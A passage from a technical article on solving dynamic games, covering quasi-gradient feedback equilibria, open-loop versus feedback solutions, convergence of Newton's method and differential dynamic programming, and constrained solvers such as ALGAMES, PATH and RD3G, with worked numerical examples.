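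The crossing has 50 steps and 14 state variables, and a general function of 14 variables has about 10¹³ distinct derivatives of order 50. Starr's 1969 attempt led to the same regress, starting instead from the derivatives of the cost-to-go.

Laine and colleagues stop this chain by treating the slopes of all later rules as constants when they differentiate the conditions at a given step, which drops every term containing a rule's second derivative. They call the resulting slope a quasi-gradient. A feedback quasi-Nash equilibrium is a trajectory that satisfies the first-order conditions with quasi-gradients in place of the true slopes. Its full name is generalized feedback quasi-Nash equilibrium, because the definition allows constraints. The definition needs no derivatives above second order and sets no condition on curvature, which has to be checked separately.

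Their solver looks for such a point by solving a sequence of LQ games. Unlike the 2019 method, it adds the second derivatives of the dynamics, weighted by each player's costates, to the cost matrices. These terms matter when the dynamics are nonlinear, as when cars turn. Without them, even the slope of the rule at the last step can be wrong, and so can the trajectory in a game with two steps. With them, the last rule has the right slope. The rule one step earlier still satisfies the exact conditions, but its quasi-gradient is generally wrong, which affects the rule one step before that. The three-turn game above is therefore about as short as an example of this error can be.

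### The bound on the policy-gradient error

Laine and colleagues bound the relative error of the quasi-gradient at step t, with steps numbered from 1 to T, by

ε · N(T − t) · ‖J⁻¹‖.

Here ε is the size of the largest dropped term, J is the matrix of derivatives that the approximation uses, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound is small if later rules are nearly linear or if players are nearly indifferent to each other's later controls, since each dropped term is the product of a later rule's curvature and a player's sensitivity to another player's later control.

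The bound becomes uninformative when the rules curve strongly, as Laine and colleagues point out. Long horizons also weaken it. At the first step of the crossing, N(T − t) is 3 × 49 = 147, so the bound guarantees an error under 100% only if ε‖J⁻¹‖ is below 1/147. In the three-turn game, ε is 1, N(T − t) is 3 at player 2's turn, and ‖J⁻¹‖ is at least 1. The bound therefore allows an error of 300% or more. The actual error is 100%, since the quasi-gradient is 0 and the true slope is −½.

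The derivation also has a gap. It bounds the error relative to the response of the *whole* remaining plan (states, controls and multipliers) to the state, but the published inequality divides by the response of the controls at step t alone. Suppose player 2's cost in the three-turn game is ½v² + ½x(2)² − ½w. With w = x(2)², the last two terms cancel, so player 2 always chooses v = 0 and the true slope is zero. The quasi-gradient is −½, so the relative error is infinite, but ε is still 1 and the bound is finite. Dividing by the response of the whole plan repairs the inequality.

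Even if the errors in the slopes are small, the trajectory may not be close to the true equilibrium, because each approximate slope enters the conditions for earlier steps and the errors build up towards the start of the game. Laine and colleagues consider the difference between the two trajectories hard or perhaps impossible to bound, and they expect it to be considerable in many cases. They still believe that the quasi-equilibrium is the closest approximation anyone can compute.

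Laine and colleagues' example is a lane change with three cars and 100 steps. The solver's residual, the total violation of the quasi-Nash conditions, fell from 96 after the first iteration to 0.000023 after the fourth. Because the residual measures only the quasi-Nash conditions, its small value is no evidence that the cars are near an exact feedback equilibrium. Laine and colleagues did not compare the solver's trajectory with the exact one, and could not easily have done so, since they regard the exact trajectory as intractable to compute.

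For an LQ game without inequality constraints, every rule is linear, so the dropped terms are zero and the approximation is exact. Linear inequality constraints make the rules piecewise linear, and the approximation stays exact wherever the set of active constraints doesn't change. Laine and colleagues claim that it is exact whenever the costs are convex and the dynamics and constraints are linear. But their argument relies on piecewise-linear rules, which convex costs don't guarantee. The one-step game in the previous section, with costs qᵢ√(1 + y²) + 0.05uᵢ², is convex with linear dynamics, but the players' best controls trace out a curve as the starting value changes. The claim holds if the costs are also quadratic.

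Later work keeps the approximation and is fairly careful in its claims. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024) uses the iterative loop to find strategies in which each player reacts to only a few others. It cites Laine and colleagues for the result that fixed points *approximately* satisfy the first-order feedback conditions, and offers no convergence results for games that are not LQ. *The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (2024) goes further for a related type of game, in which the players move in a fixed order within each step and see the choices made before theirs. Its solver chooses each LQ game so that the LQ game's first-order conditions match those of the nonlinear game. The paper proves that the solver converges exponentially, but to an approximate equilibrium, because the method also uses quasi-gradients.

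### Open-loop and feedback answers in the same LQ game

Errors in the gains matter because the gains can change the solution a lot. Setting them all to zero, the extreme case, gives the open-loop equilibrium, which usually differs from the feedback equilibrium even in an LQ game, where both solutions are exact. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats open-loop and feedback as the extremes of a range of information structures.

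In the two-step game from the previous section, two players push x towards zero and player 2 cares twice as much. Under open-loop play, player i's last push is −qᵢx(2), and its first push is −qᵢ(x(1) + x(2)), because a first push changes both later states by the same amount. Solving these equations gives first pushes of −0.263x and −0.526x for players 1 and 2, compared with −0.25x and −0.528x in the feedback solution.

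| Starting from x = 18 | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First pushes, players 1 and 2 | −4.74, −9.47 | −4.5, −9.5 |
| x after the first step | 3.79 | 4 |
| Second pushes, players 1 and 2 | −0.95, −1.89 | −1, −2 |
| x at the end | 0.95 | 1 |
| Cost to player 1 | 19.30 | 19.13 |
| Cost to player 2 | 61.93 | 64.13 |

Player 1 does less in the feedback game because, as in the previous section, it expects player 2 to remove half of any extra unit of x at the last step. In the open-loop game, player 2's push is fixed in advance and doesn't respond to extra x. Player 1's marginal cost of leaving x is therefore x(1) + x(2) in the open-loop game and x(1) + ½x(2) in the feedback game. Since x(2) is a quarter of x(1) in both games, the marginal cost is 1.25x(1) in the open-loop game and 1.125x(1) in the feedback game, which is 10% lower.

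Player 2 has the same incentive, but player 1 would remove only a quarter of an extra unit, so player 2's marginal cost falls by just 5%, from 2.5x(1) to 2.375x(1). Since player 1 also leaves more to do, player 2 ends up pushing slightly harder. Player 1's cost falls by 0.17 and player 2's rises by 2.2, so here the ability to react makes player 2 worse off.

The feedback trajectory is not an open-loop equilibrium either. If player 2 were going to push −9.5 and then −2 no matter what player 1 did, player 1 could switch to −4.7 and −0.9 and lower its cost from 19.125 to 19.075.

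Zero-sum games are an exception. Gupta and colleagues cite the result that when a two-player zero-sum LQ game has a unique equilibrium of each kind, the two equilibria produce the same trajectory. This agrees with the fixed-point equations above, where the gains have no effect in such games.

### How large the difference can be

Feedback equilibria are harder to compute, so it would help to know in advance when an open-loop solution is close enough. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies LQ games in which each player controls only its own state, as cars do, and the players interact only through costs on each other's states.

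Chiu and colleagues' main tool is an auxiliary game. Player i's cost matrix Qᵢ has a block of rows for each player's state, and the auxiliary game keeps the block for player i's own state and sets the rest to zero. An open-loop player can influence only its own state, so only those rows enter its conditions. Chiu and colleagues prove that running the *feedback* recursion on the auxiliary game produces the *open-loop* gains of the original game. If the recursion gives the same gains for both games, the open-loop and feedback trajectories coincide from every starting state. The simplest case is a game in which no player's cost depends on another player's state.

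Otherwise, the size of the deleted rows limits the difference. Let ε now be the largest norm of Qᵢ minus its auxiliary version. The bound starts from ε at the final time and works backwards. Write M for the stacked matrix that the recursion inverts at each step, S for the right-hand side of the same system, and P for the stacked gains. With δM and δS for the changes in M and S between the two games, the difference between the gains is at most

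‖M⁻¹‖ / (1 − ‖M⁻¹‖δM) · (‖P‖δM + δS),

provided that ‖M⁻¹‖δM is less than 1. Further inequalities bound δM and δS through the cost-to-go matrices one step later.

Chiu and colleagues show that the bound can be nearly tight, using a ten-step example with a heavy penalty on control. The bound exceeds the true change in the gains by about 1% at the last step but is loose near the start of the horizon. The example compares the feedback gains of two games with slightly different costs, so it tests the underlying inequality rather than a gap between open-loop and feedback play.

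The two-step game fits their setting if each player's own state is the running total of its pushes and x is the sum of the two states. Player 2's deleted row then has norm 2.83, so ε = 2.83, and the inequality for the last step allows δM to be as large as 4. The formula requires δM to be less than about 0.97, so the bound computed from ε alone is uninformative. The actual differences in the first gains are only 0.013 and 0.0015.

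Chiu and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale by simulating 10,000 two-player, ten-step games with sampled cost matrices. Many of the games had large deleted rows but almost no difference in gains. Strong dependence on the other player's state is therefore a poor predictor of a difference between open-loop and feedback play, though weak dependence guarantees that the two will be close.

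## When does Newton's method converge to an equilibrium?

If all players commit to fixed control sequences, no player's first-order conditions contain the other players' feedback rules, so the conditions avoid the ever-higher derivatives that arise in feedback games. A solver can apply Newton's method to the exact open-loop conditions. Without inequality constraints, these conditions set the derivative of each player's objective with respect to each of that player's own controls to zero, and a textbook theorem gives the rate of convergence.

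### The Newton step

Write g(u) for the vector that stacks every player's own gradient:

g(u) = (∂J₁/∂u₁, …, ∂J_N/∂u_N).

A stationary point is a plan with g(u) = 0. The joint Jacobian, ∂g/∂u, is the matrix of derivatives of all these slopes with respect to all the controls. From a current plan u, Newton's method finds the change δu that would bring every slope to zero if the slopes were linear:

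(∂g/∂u) δu = −g(u).

It then replaces u with u + δu and repeats. In the two-step game, where two players push x from 18 towards zero and player 2 cares twice as much, the joint Jacobian is a four-by-four matrix:

| Slope | u₁(0) | u₁(1) | u₂(0) | u₂(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ in u₁(0) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| J₁ in u₁(1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| J₂ in u₂(0) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| J₂ in u₂(1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

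The top-left and bottom-right blocks are the second derivatives of each player's cost with respect to that player's own actions. The other two blocks show how each player's gradient changes with the other player's actions. With a single player, the matrix would be the second derivative of one function and therefore symmetric, but here it generally isn't, because the rows come from different costs.

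If both players start by doing nothing, the four slopes are 36, 18, 72 and 36, and solving the system gives the open-loop equilibrium from the previous section. One step is enough because the slopes in this game are linear.

Di and Lamperski point out that the Newton step solves a quadratic game. In this game, each player's cost Jᵢ(u) is replaced by its second-order Taylor expansion in all the controls, and each player minimises its own expansion over its own part of δu. Setting each player's slope to zero gives exactly the Newton equation. The step solves the game as long as every expansion curves upward in the player's own controls. Otherwise the equation still has a solution, but it may maximise a player's expansion instead of minimising it.

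### Solving the step stage by stage

The Newton equation for the crossing has 300 unknowns. Ordinary elimination takes about 300³/3, or nine million, multiplications, and doubling the horizon multiplies that by eight. In single-player control, this amount of computation was once an argument for differential dynamic programming (DDP), which handles one time step at a time. But Dunn and Bertsekas (1989), in *Efficient Dynamic Programming Implementations of Newton's Method for Unconstrained Optimal Control Problems*, showed that a backward recursion can also compute the exact Newton step, with computation that grows only linearly with the number of time steps.

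Di (2021), in *First-Order Algorithms for Unconstrained/Constrained Dynamic Games and Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems*, a doctoral thesis, does the same for games. The calculation has four parts:

1. Simulate the current plan and linearise the dynamics around it, which gives the matrices A and Bᵢ.
2. Run the backward sweep for each player's costate pᵢ.
3. Add the second derivatives of the dynamics, weighted by the costate at the next step, to each player's cost curvature. This accounts for the fact that a change of controls also changes the states at second order.
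4. Solve the resulting LQ game for its open-loop equilibrium, going backwards for the gains and then forwards for δu.

The last part resembles the feedback recursion, and the gains come from the same kind of stacked system at each step. The weights differ. Leaving out cross terms between states and controls, the open-loop weights follow

Sᵢ(k) = Qᵢ + AᵀSᵢ(k+1)F,

where the feedback recursion has Zᵢ(k) = Qᵢ + PᵢᵀRᵢPᵢ + FᵀZᵢ(k+1)F. The matrix F describes how the state moves when everybody plays the equilibrium. The open-loop formula has Aᵀ on the left instead of Fᵀ because, when player i asks what a change of state would cost, the other players' controls stay fixed. With one player the two formulas agree. In the two-step game, the open-loop weights at the first step are 1.25 and 2.5, compared with 1.125 and 2.375 in the feedback recursion, and they give the gains 0.263 and 0.526 of the open-loop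 solution.

For the crossing, a single system of 300 equations becomes 50 systems of six, plus some products of 14-by-14 matrices, and doubling the horizon only doubles the work. The solver uses the gains only to compute δu, which it adds to the old controls. The players do not use the gains as rules for reacting to the state.

### Smoothness, invertibility and curvature

Di's convergence theorem rests on three assumptions, which do different jobs.

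Smoothness means that the slopes, g, are differentiable and that their derivative is locally Lipschitz, so it doesn't change too abruptly. This holds if the costs and dynamics have Lipschitz second derivatives. The crossing game doesn't meet this condition because the second derivative of its proximity penalty, (d₀ − r)², has a jump. A cubic penalty, (d₀ − r)³, would meet it.

The second assumption is that the joint Jacobian is invertible at the stationary point u*. Together with smoothness, this gives local quadratic convergence, meaning that if the solver starts close enough to u*, each new error is at most a constant times the square of the last one. Once the error is small, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step. The theorem does not specify how close the starting point must be.

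Neither assumption guarantees that u* is an equilibrium, so Di also assumes that each player's cost has positive definite curvature in that player's own controls. By a theorem of Ratliff and colleagues, a stationary point that meets this condition is a strict local open-loop equilibrium. Di calls the condition necessary, which is slightly too strong, since u⁴ has a strict minimum at u = 0, where its curvature is zero.

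Readers used to single-player optimisation may expect positive curvature to take care of invertibility, since there the two matrices are the same. In a game, own-curvature fixes only the diagonal blocks. Take the costs

J₁ = u₁²/2 + 2u₁u₂ and J₂ = u₂²/2 + u₁u₂/2.

Each player's cost has curvature 1 in that player's own control, but the joint Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (0.5, 1), so its determinant is 1 − 1 = 0. The first row is twice the second, so both players' conditions describe the same line, u₁ = −2u₂. Every point on that line is an equilibrium, and the Newton step is not unique. If we add a term u₁ to the first cost, the conditions become u₁ + 2u₂ = −1 and u₁ + 2u₂ = 0, so the game has no equilibrium and no Newton step exists. A nearly singular Jacobian can make the steps very large. If the 0.5 were 0.49, the determinant would be 0.02, and a small slope in the second player's cost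 would contribute a change in u₁ a hundred times as large.

The stage-by-stage recursion needs slightly more than an invertible joint Jacobian. The small matrix at a given stage can be singular even when the joint Jacobian is invertible, contrary to Di and Lamperski's argument. Suppose player 1 first picks a number x at a cost of x², and then the two players play the game above with an extra term x·u₁ in player 1's cost. The derivatives of each player's cost with respect to its own variables are 2x + u₁ and x + u₁ + 2u₂ for player 1, and u₁/2 + u₂ for player 2. They are all zero only at x = u₁ = u₂ = 0, the joint Jacobian has determinant −1, and each player's Hessian in its own variables is positive definite. All three assumptions hold, yet the last-stage matrix is the singular one with rows (1, 2) and (0.5, 1), so the recursion fails at its first division. A solver that eliminated the unknowns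 in another order would solve the system.

### Newton's method in the corridor

The corridor game, in which two people walking towards each other choose sideways offsets a and b, has two equilibria and one stationary point that is not an equilibrium. Its joint Jacobian has 1 + c on the diagonal and −c off it, where c = 2((a−b)² − 1)exp(−(a−b)²/2). The two slopes always add up to a + b, which is linear, so a single Newton step from any start lands on the line b = −a (if the step exists). After that we can write a = −b = x and follow one number, with

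x_new = x − (x − 4x·exp(−2x²)) / (1 + 4(4x² − 1)exp(−2x²)).

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.8326 | 0.8326 | Equilibrium at 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 1.213 | 0.741 | 0.836 | Equilibrium at 0.833 |
| 0.45 | 1.972 | 0.050 | −0.0007 | (0, 0), not an equilibrium |
| 0.404 | −417 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0), not an equilibrium |
| 0.35 | −0.900 | −0.832 | −0.8326 | Equilibrium at −0.833 |
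| 0.2 | −0.056 | 0.001 | 0.000 | (0, 0), not an equilibrium |

The run from 1.0 behaves as the theorem predicts. Its errors are 0.17, then 0.007, then 0.000009, and the next would be around 10⁻¹¹.

The run from 0.2 converges just as fast to (0, 0), where both people walk straight at each other. This is also consistent with the theorem, because the joint Jacobian at (0, 0) has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1) and determinant −3. It is therefore invertible, and Newton's method converges to (0, 0) from anywhere close by. Only the curvature assumption fails there. At x = 0.2, each person's own-curvature is about −0.55, so the parabola fitted to each cost opens downwards, and the Newton step moves each person towards the top of their own parabola. Zhang and Tsiotras, among others, add corrections and checks to Newton's method to deal with such false solutions.

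Near x = 0.404, the denominator passes through zero. Both own-curvatures are positive there, but every entry of the joint Jacobian is ½, so the matrix is singular. From a start at 0.404, the first step sends the two people more than 400 units off to opposite sides. They no longer affect each other there, and the only cost left is for leaving the middle, so the next step takes both back to the centre line, at (0, 0). The start at 0.45 fails for the same reason, even though it is nearer to the equilibrium than the start at 0.35, which ends up on the opposite side of the corridor.

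Stronger convergence results exist for some games. *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games* (2026) proves local superlinear convergence for open-loop LQ games with an infinite horizon, meaning that the error shrinks by an ever larger factor. It also proves convergence from any starting point when a line search controls the step length.

### Does differential dynamic programming inherit the rate?

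DDP for games works backwards in time. At each step, it adds each player's immediate cost to that player's approximate cost-to-go at the next state, replaces the sum with a quadratic in the state and controls, and solves the resulting small quadratic game for the players' new affine feedback rules. After the backward pass, it simulates the true dynamics under these rules. Unlike the iterative LQ solver, which also produces feedback rules, it keeps the second derivatives of the dynamics.

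*Differential Dynamic Programming for Nonlinear Dynamic Games* claimed in 2018 that the method converges quadratically near a strict Nash equilibrium, and Di and Lamperski set out a longer proof. They adapted an argument from single-player control, which runs as follows:

1. Start at a distance ε from a stationary point u*. Newton's step lands within a constant times ε² of u*.
2. Compare the backward recursions of the two methods. They differ only in the weights on the second derivatives of the dynamics, where one uses the costate and the other the slope of the approximate cost-to-go.
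3. Near u*, the slopes of the cost in the controls are of order ε. The two sets of weights then differ by order ε, and so do the gains.
4. The constants in the rules are themselves of order ε and differ by only ε². The gains multiply changes of state that are also of order ε, so their difference contributes ε² as well.
5. The two updates are therefore within order ε² of each other, and DDP also lands within order ε² of u*.

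This works with one player, but in a game the third step fails because it requires the slope of player i's cost to be small with respect to *every* player's controls. At an equilibrium, only the slope with respect to player i's own controls is zero. For example, at the open-loop equilibrium of the two-step game, the slope of player 1's cost with respect to player 2's first push is 4.74.

The recursion that Di and Lamperski call a stagewise Newton method finds the feedback equilibrium of the quadratic game, whereas the Newton step on the stacked slopes finds the open-loop equilibrium. The two-step game is a counterexample to their theorem. It is smooth, its joint Jacobian is invertible, and both own-curvatures are positive definite, but if DDP starts exactly at the open-loop equilibrium, one pass moves the first pushes from −4.74 and −9.47 to the feedback values of −4.5 and −9.5, where they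 stay.

DDP may still converge to one of its own stationary points, but not necessarily quadratically. In the three-player game where player 3 picks w after seeing x(2), the dynamics are linear, so DDP takes the same steps as the iterative LQ solver, and each pass only halves the error.

Di's thesis distinguishes Newton's method from the earlier recursion, which it renames "approximated Bellman recursion". It derives the open-loop recursion for the true Newton step and claims quadratic convergence only for Newton's method. The journal version, Di and Lamperski's *Newton's Method, Bellman Recursion and Differential Dynamic Programming*, makes the same distinction.

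The thesis also runs all three methods on a ten-step game between an owner and a dog. The owner wants to finish at position 1 and keep the dog near 2, while the dog tries to catch up with the owner. Under both feedback methods, the owner overshoots 1 to hold the dog in place and then comes back. Newton's method finds a different, open-loop trajectory. The two feedback methods also give different trajectories from each other, which Di attributes to a distant starting point and to regularisation, a term added to the curvature matrices to keep the steps small. But the methods weight the dynamics' second derivatives differently, which changes the gains, so in general they would have different stationary points anyway.

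Di interprets the error curves, which cover 1,000 iterations for Newton and 300 for the other methods, as evidence of quadratic convergence. This is doubtful because a quadratic method typically reduces an error of 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁶ in about four steps. For the feedback methods, Di raised the smallest eigenvalue of each curvature matrix to 30, and a constant shift like that slows any Newton-like method to linear convergence. For example, if 30 were added to the diagonal of the corridor's joint Jacobian, each step would reduce the remaining distance to the equilibrium by only about 8%.

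### The approximate feedback result

For the feedback rules, Di and Lamperski prove only the O(ε²) bound on what a player can gain by deviating. The bound holds once DDP or the Bellman recursion has reached a stationary trajectory, provided the system starts within a small distance ε of that trajectory and the other players follow their computed rules. The thesis assumes that such a trajectory exists and doesn't prove that either method finds one.

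The proof is for one player at a time, with the others following their rules, which leaves a single-player control problem. The quadratic approximation of this problem is the same as that player's part of the quadratic game, so the computed rule is optimal for the approximation. A Taylor expansion then bounds the loss from using that rule in the true problem.

The O(ε²) bound is weaker than it looks because it holds even if the gains are wrong. On the stationary trajectory, each player's cost has zero slope in its own control, so if the state is off by ε and the player's reaction is wrong by an amount proportional to ε, the loss is of order ε². Even rules that ignore the state satisfy the bound. For example, suppose both players in the two-step game keep their open-loop pushes and x is off by δ before the last push. By not adjusting, player 1 loses δ²/4 and player 2 loses 2δ²/3. The open-loop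 plan is therefore also a local O(ε²) feedback equilibrium, although its trajectory differs from that of the exact feedback solution.

A rule with the correct slope would lose much less, on the order of ε⁴. In the three-player game, player 3's computed rule has the correct slope and loses only δ⁴/2 at a distance δ from the trajectory. But the point DDP converges to in that game is still not the feedback equilibrium. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the other players follow their computed rules.

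## How do solvers handle collision limits and other shared constraints?

The crossing game only penalizes closeness, so two cars may still touch if they gain enough on their other objectives. A hard limit, such as a minimum distance of 3 m at every step, rules that out. But Newton's method solves equations, so it can't directly handle a limit, which is an inequality. The limit also matters only at the steps where the cars would otherwise come too close, and we don't know which steps those are until we solve the game. Solvers for constrained games differ mainly in how they find these steps.

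### The stacked KKT conditions

Write every limit as Cⱼ(u) ≤ 0, where u contains all the players' controls. At the crossing, a minimum distance for each of the three pairs at each of the 50 steps gives 150 limits. Player i minimises Jᵢ over its own controls, subject to the limits, with everybody else's controls fixed. A limit is active if Cⱼ = 0. If the plan is a local minimum for player i, and the slopes of the active limits in player i's controls are linearly independent, then there are numbers μᵢⱼ, called multipliers, such that

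∂Jᵢ/∂uᵢ + Σⱼ μᵢⱼ ∂Cⱼ/∂uᵢ = 0,

Cⱼ ≤ 0, μᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and μᵢⱼCⱼ = 0 for every limit j.

Together, these conditions for all the players are called the stacked KKT conditions. The multiplier measures how fast player i's cost would fall if the limit became slightly looser. The last condition, complementarity, makes the multiplier zero for any limit that isn't active. If we knew which limits were active, we could treat those as equalities, drop the others and be left with a system of equations. But 150 limits have 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible active sets.

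Many solvers also keep the states as unknowns and treat the dynamics as equality constraints. The multipliers of those constraints are the costates pᵢ(k) from the backward sweep. For the crossing, this gives 700 state variables, 300 controls and, if each player has a costate for the whole joint state, 2,100 costates. The system is about ten times as large as a system in the controls alone, but its matrix is mostly zeros because each time step is linked only to its neighbours.

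### One multiplier per limit, or one per player

Take again the two people with costs a²/2 and b²/2 who must keep a − b ≥ 1. With C = 1 − a + b, the conditions on the slopes are

a − μ₁ = 0 and b + μ₂ = 0.

On the limit, a − b = 1, so μ₁ + μ₂ = 1. Each pair of non-negative multipliers with this sum corresponds to one of the equilibria on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, −1).

The same thing happens in large games. Each active collision limit adds one equation but two unknowns, a Lagrange multiplier for each of the two players involved. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) examined an equilibrium for three cars with 17 active limits and found 17 independent directions in which the unknowns could move without violating the linearised conditions. Taking small steps in these directions and solving again gave a continuum of equilibria. Most of the variation lay along two directions,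 each of which favoured one car over the others.

The usual fix is to require μ₁ = μ₂, which gives a normalized, or variational, equilibrium. In the example, both multipliers are then ½, and the only equilibrium left is the even split (0.5, −0.5). This requirement excludes every equilibrium in which one person moves more than the other, including the one where the first person has right of way and the second goes around.

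Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret the shared multiplier as a kind of fairness, but the equilibrium it selects depends on the units of the costs. Multiplying the first person's cost by 9 changes neither that person's preferences nor the set of generalized equilibria. However, the equal-multiplier conditions become 9a = μ and b = −μ, and the normalized equilibrium moves to (0.1, −0.9).

A game can also have equilibria but no normalized one. Suppose the first player's cost is a and the second's is −2b, with the same constraint. The first player wants to minimize a and the second wants to maximize b, so every point with a − b = 1 is an equilibrium. At all of these points the players' Lagrange multipliers on the constraint are 1 and 2, so a solver that requires equal multipliers cannot find a solution.

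Giving all players the same multiplier for a shared constraint doesn't single out one of several separate equilibria, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. If the constraint in the first example were |a − b| ≥ 1, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) would both be normalized equilibria.

### Penalties, prices and slacks

The backward recursion of an iterative LQ solver cannot enforce a hard limit directly, so solvers usually add ½ρC² to each player's cost wherever C is positive, with a large weight ρ. In the example, the players then settle at a = −b = ρ/(1 + 2ρ), which violates the limit by 1/(1 + 2ρ). The violation is about 0.005 at ρ = 100 and about 0.001 at ρ = 500, and no finite weight removes it entirely.

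Large penalty weights make the costs curve sharply near the limit, so a quadratic fitted on one side of the limit is inaccurate on the other. Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran the iterative LQ solver with a tolerance of 0.001 on violations. A weight of 100 was enough for merging, but at an intersection with two or four players, the violation stopped falling until they raised the weight to 1,000, which slowed the solver. In several runs, the solution oscillated.

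The weights also determine which equilibrium the solver finds. If the first person's weight is 900 and the second's is 100, the answer is close to (0.9, −0.1), because each person's effective multiplier is their weight times the same violation. A designer who tunes each person's penalty separately is therefore also choosing who gives way.

ALGAMES, the solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues, keeps the penalty but adds a price. Each player's cost becomes

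Jᵢ + μᵀC + ½ρC²,

where μ and ρ are the same for everybody, and the penalty is off only where a limit holds with room to spare and its price is zero. This is an augmented Lagrangian. With μ and ρ fixed, there are no inequalities left, and ALGAMES applies Newton's method to the players' slopes and the dynamics together. When the inner solve has finished, it updates the price to max(0, μ + ρC), multiplies ρ by 10 and solves again. The update turns the remaining violation into a higher price, so the penalty has less to do in the next round. Since all players start from the same prices and update them in the same way, the prices stay equal, and any equilibrium that ALGAMES finds is a normalized one.

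An interior-point method approaches the limit from the other side. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, give each limit a slack variable s and solve

C + s = 0 and μs = τ, with s and μ both positive,

along with the slope and dynamics equations. They shrink τ towards zero as the solver proceeds. With τ = 0, a row of the Newton matrix vanishes when s and μ both approach zero, and a positive τ keeps them apart. The starting plan may violate the limits, because the violation simply appears as an error in C + s = 0. Their solver, which they call CPS, also uses a common price, and they note that this restricts it to a strict subset of the equilibria.

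These are the gaps a − b after each of three rounds for the two people who must keep a − b ≥ 1.

| Round | Soft penalty, ρ = 1, 10, 100 | Augmented Lagrangian, same ρ | Interior point, τ = 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 1.171 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.99992 | 1.020 |

With the same weights, the augmented Lagrangian method ends about 60 times closer to the limit than the penalty method. The interior-point plans keep the required distance in every round, but in a nonlinear game this holds only once the error in C + s = 0 reaches zero.

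### What ALGAMES guarantees

Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that each inner problem is guaranteed to converge locally, because it is an unconstrained game and Di and Lamperski proved that Newton's method converges locally for those. They say the whole method is not guaranteed to converge globally to a generalized equilibrium.

Even the local guarantee does not fully apply to ALGAMES. Di and Lamperski's theorem covers the exact Newton step, but ALGAMES adds regularisation and drops some second derivatives of the constraints to save time. The theorem also requires smooth gradients. When a constraint's Lagrange multiplier is zero, the second derivative of its penalty jumps at C = 0, so the theorem does not cover a solution exactly at that point. When the multiplier is positive, the penalty acts on both sides of C = 0 and the jump disappears. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suspect that this is why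 ALGAMES did not oscillate in their tests.

Nobody has shown that the sequence of inner solutions converges. Each inner solve starts from the previous solution, but ρ has grown tenfold since then, and no theorem guarantees that this starting point is close enough for the next solve to succeed. If the method does converge, the result satisfies the KKT conditions with equal multipliers across players. A separate check is needed to determine whether each player's cost curves upward there.

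### Working out which limits are active

A mixed complementarity problem pairs each unknown with a function. If the unknown is free, its function must be zero. If the unknown must be non-negative, its function must be non-negative too, and at least one of the two must be zero. The players' stacked KKT conditions already have this form when all players share the same multiplier for each shared constraint. Each control pairs with the slope of its player's Lagrangian, and each multiplier pairs with −Cⱼ. In the example, a pairs with a − μ, b with b + μ, and μ with a − b − 1.

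The PATH solver works on this problem directly. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2024) describes it as the state of the art for open-loop games. At each iteration, PATH replaces the functions with their linear approximations but keeps the pairing rules. It solves this linear problem by pivoting, which switches limits between active and inactive one at a time, and uses the solution as its target. The example is already linear. If μ were 0, both people would be in the middle and the third function would be −1, so μ must be positive. The other conditions then give μ = ½.

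The PATH solver uses the true, asymmetric matrix of second derivatives. Its steps converge quadratically near a solution if the derivatives are Lipschitz continuous and the linearized problem at that solution has a locally unique solution that changes stably with the data. Giving each player a separate multiplier on a shared constraint would violate the second condition, because the equilibria would no longer be isolated.

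An active-set method estimates which limits are active at the start of each iteration. In *Residual Descent Differential Dynamic Game (RD3G)*, Zhang and Tsiotras (2024) add an equation Cⱼ = 0, with a Lagrange multiplier, for every limit that the current plan reaches or violates. The other limits have no multiplier and are handled by a logarithmic barrier in the costs, which grows as the plan approaches them. A Newton step on the resulting equations gives the search direction. Because only the active limits enter the Newton matrix, it can be much smaller than if all limits were included. The eight-car games that Zhang and Tsiotras used to test their later inertia-corrected solver have 2,240 collision limits and only 960 state and control variables.

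RD3G gives each player its own multiplier and repeats each active limit in both players' equations. The Newton matrix then has two identical rows, so it is singular and many steps are possible. RD3G computes the step with a least-squares routine, which picks the shortest possible step if it starts from zero. In the example with a − b ≥ 1 and zero initial multipliers, starting with both people at 0 gives (0.5, −0.5), starting with both at 1 gives (1, 0), and starting with both at −1 gives (0, −1). RD3G can therefore reach equilibria that a common multiplier excludes, but the initial guess determines which one it reaches.

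RD3G can also accept a point that isn't an equilibrium, because its published stopping test doesn't check the signs of the Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the only constraint is a − b ≥ −1, and the two players start at (−1, 1), which violates it. The shortest step leads to (−0.5, 0.5), exactly on the limit, with both multipliers at −0.5. All the equations hold, so the test would accept the point, even though both players would rather move towards the middle and the constraint allows it. The KKT conditions, as Zhang and Tsiotras list them, exclude the point because its multipliers are negative.

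The RD3G paper proves no convergence theorem, and the superlinear rate it cites for its barrier schedule comes from single-player optimisation. The inertia-corrected solver, which also gives each player a separate multiplier for a shared constraint, does have a proof of local quadratic convergence. The proof assumes that the joint matrix is invertible, but when a collision limit is active, two rows of that matrix are identical. The theorem therefore covers only equilibria at which no shared limit is active.

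### DG-SQP's single quadratic program

Zhu and Borrelli's own solver, DG-SQP, replaces the game at each iteration with a single-player problem. Let h stack every player's own gradient, let G be the matrix of slopes of the limits, and let L be the joint Jacobian with the limits included, each weighted by its common price. DG-SQP computes its step p from

minimise ½pᵀBp + hᵀp subject to C + Gp ≤ 0.

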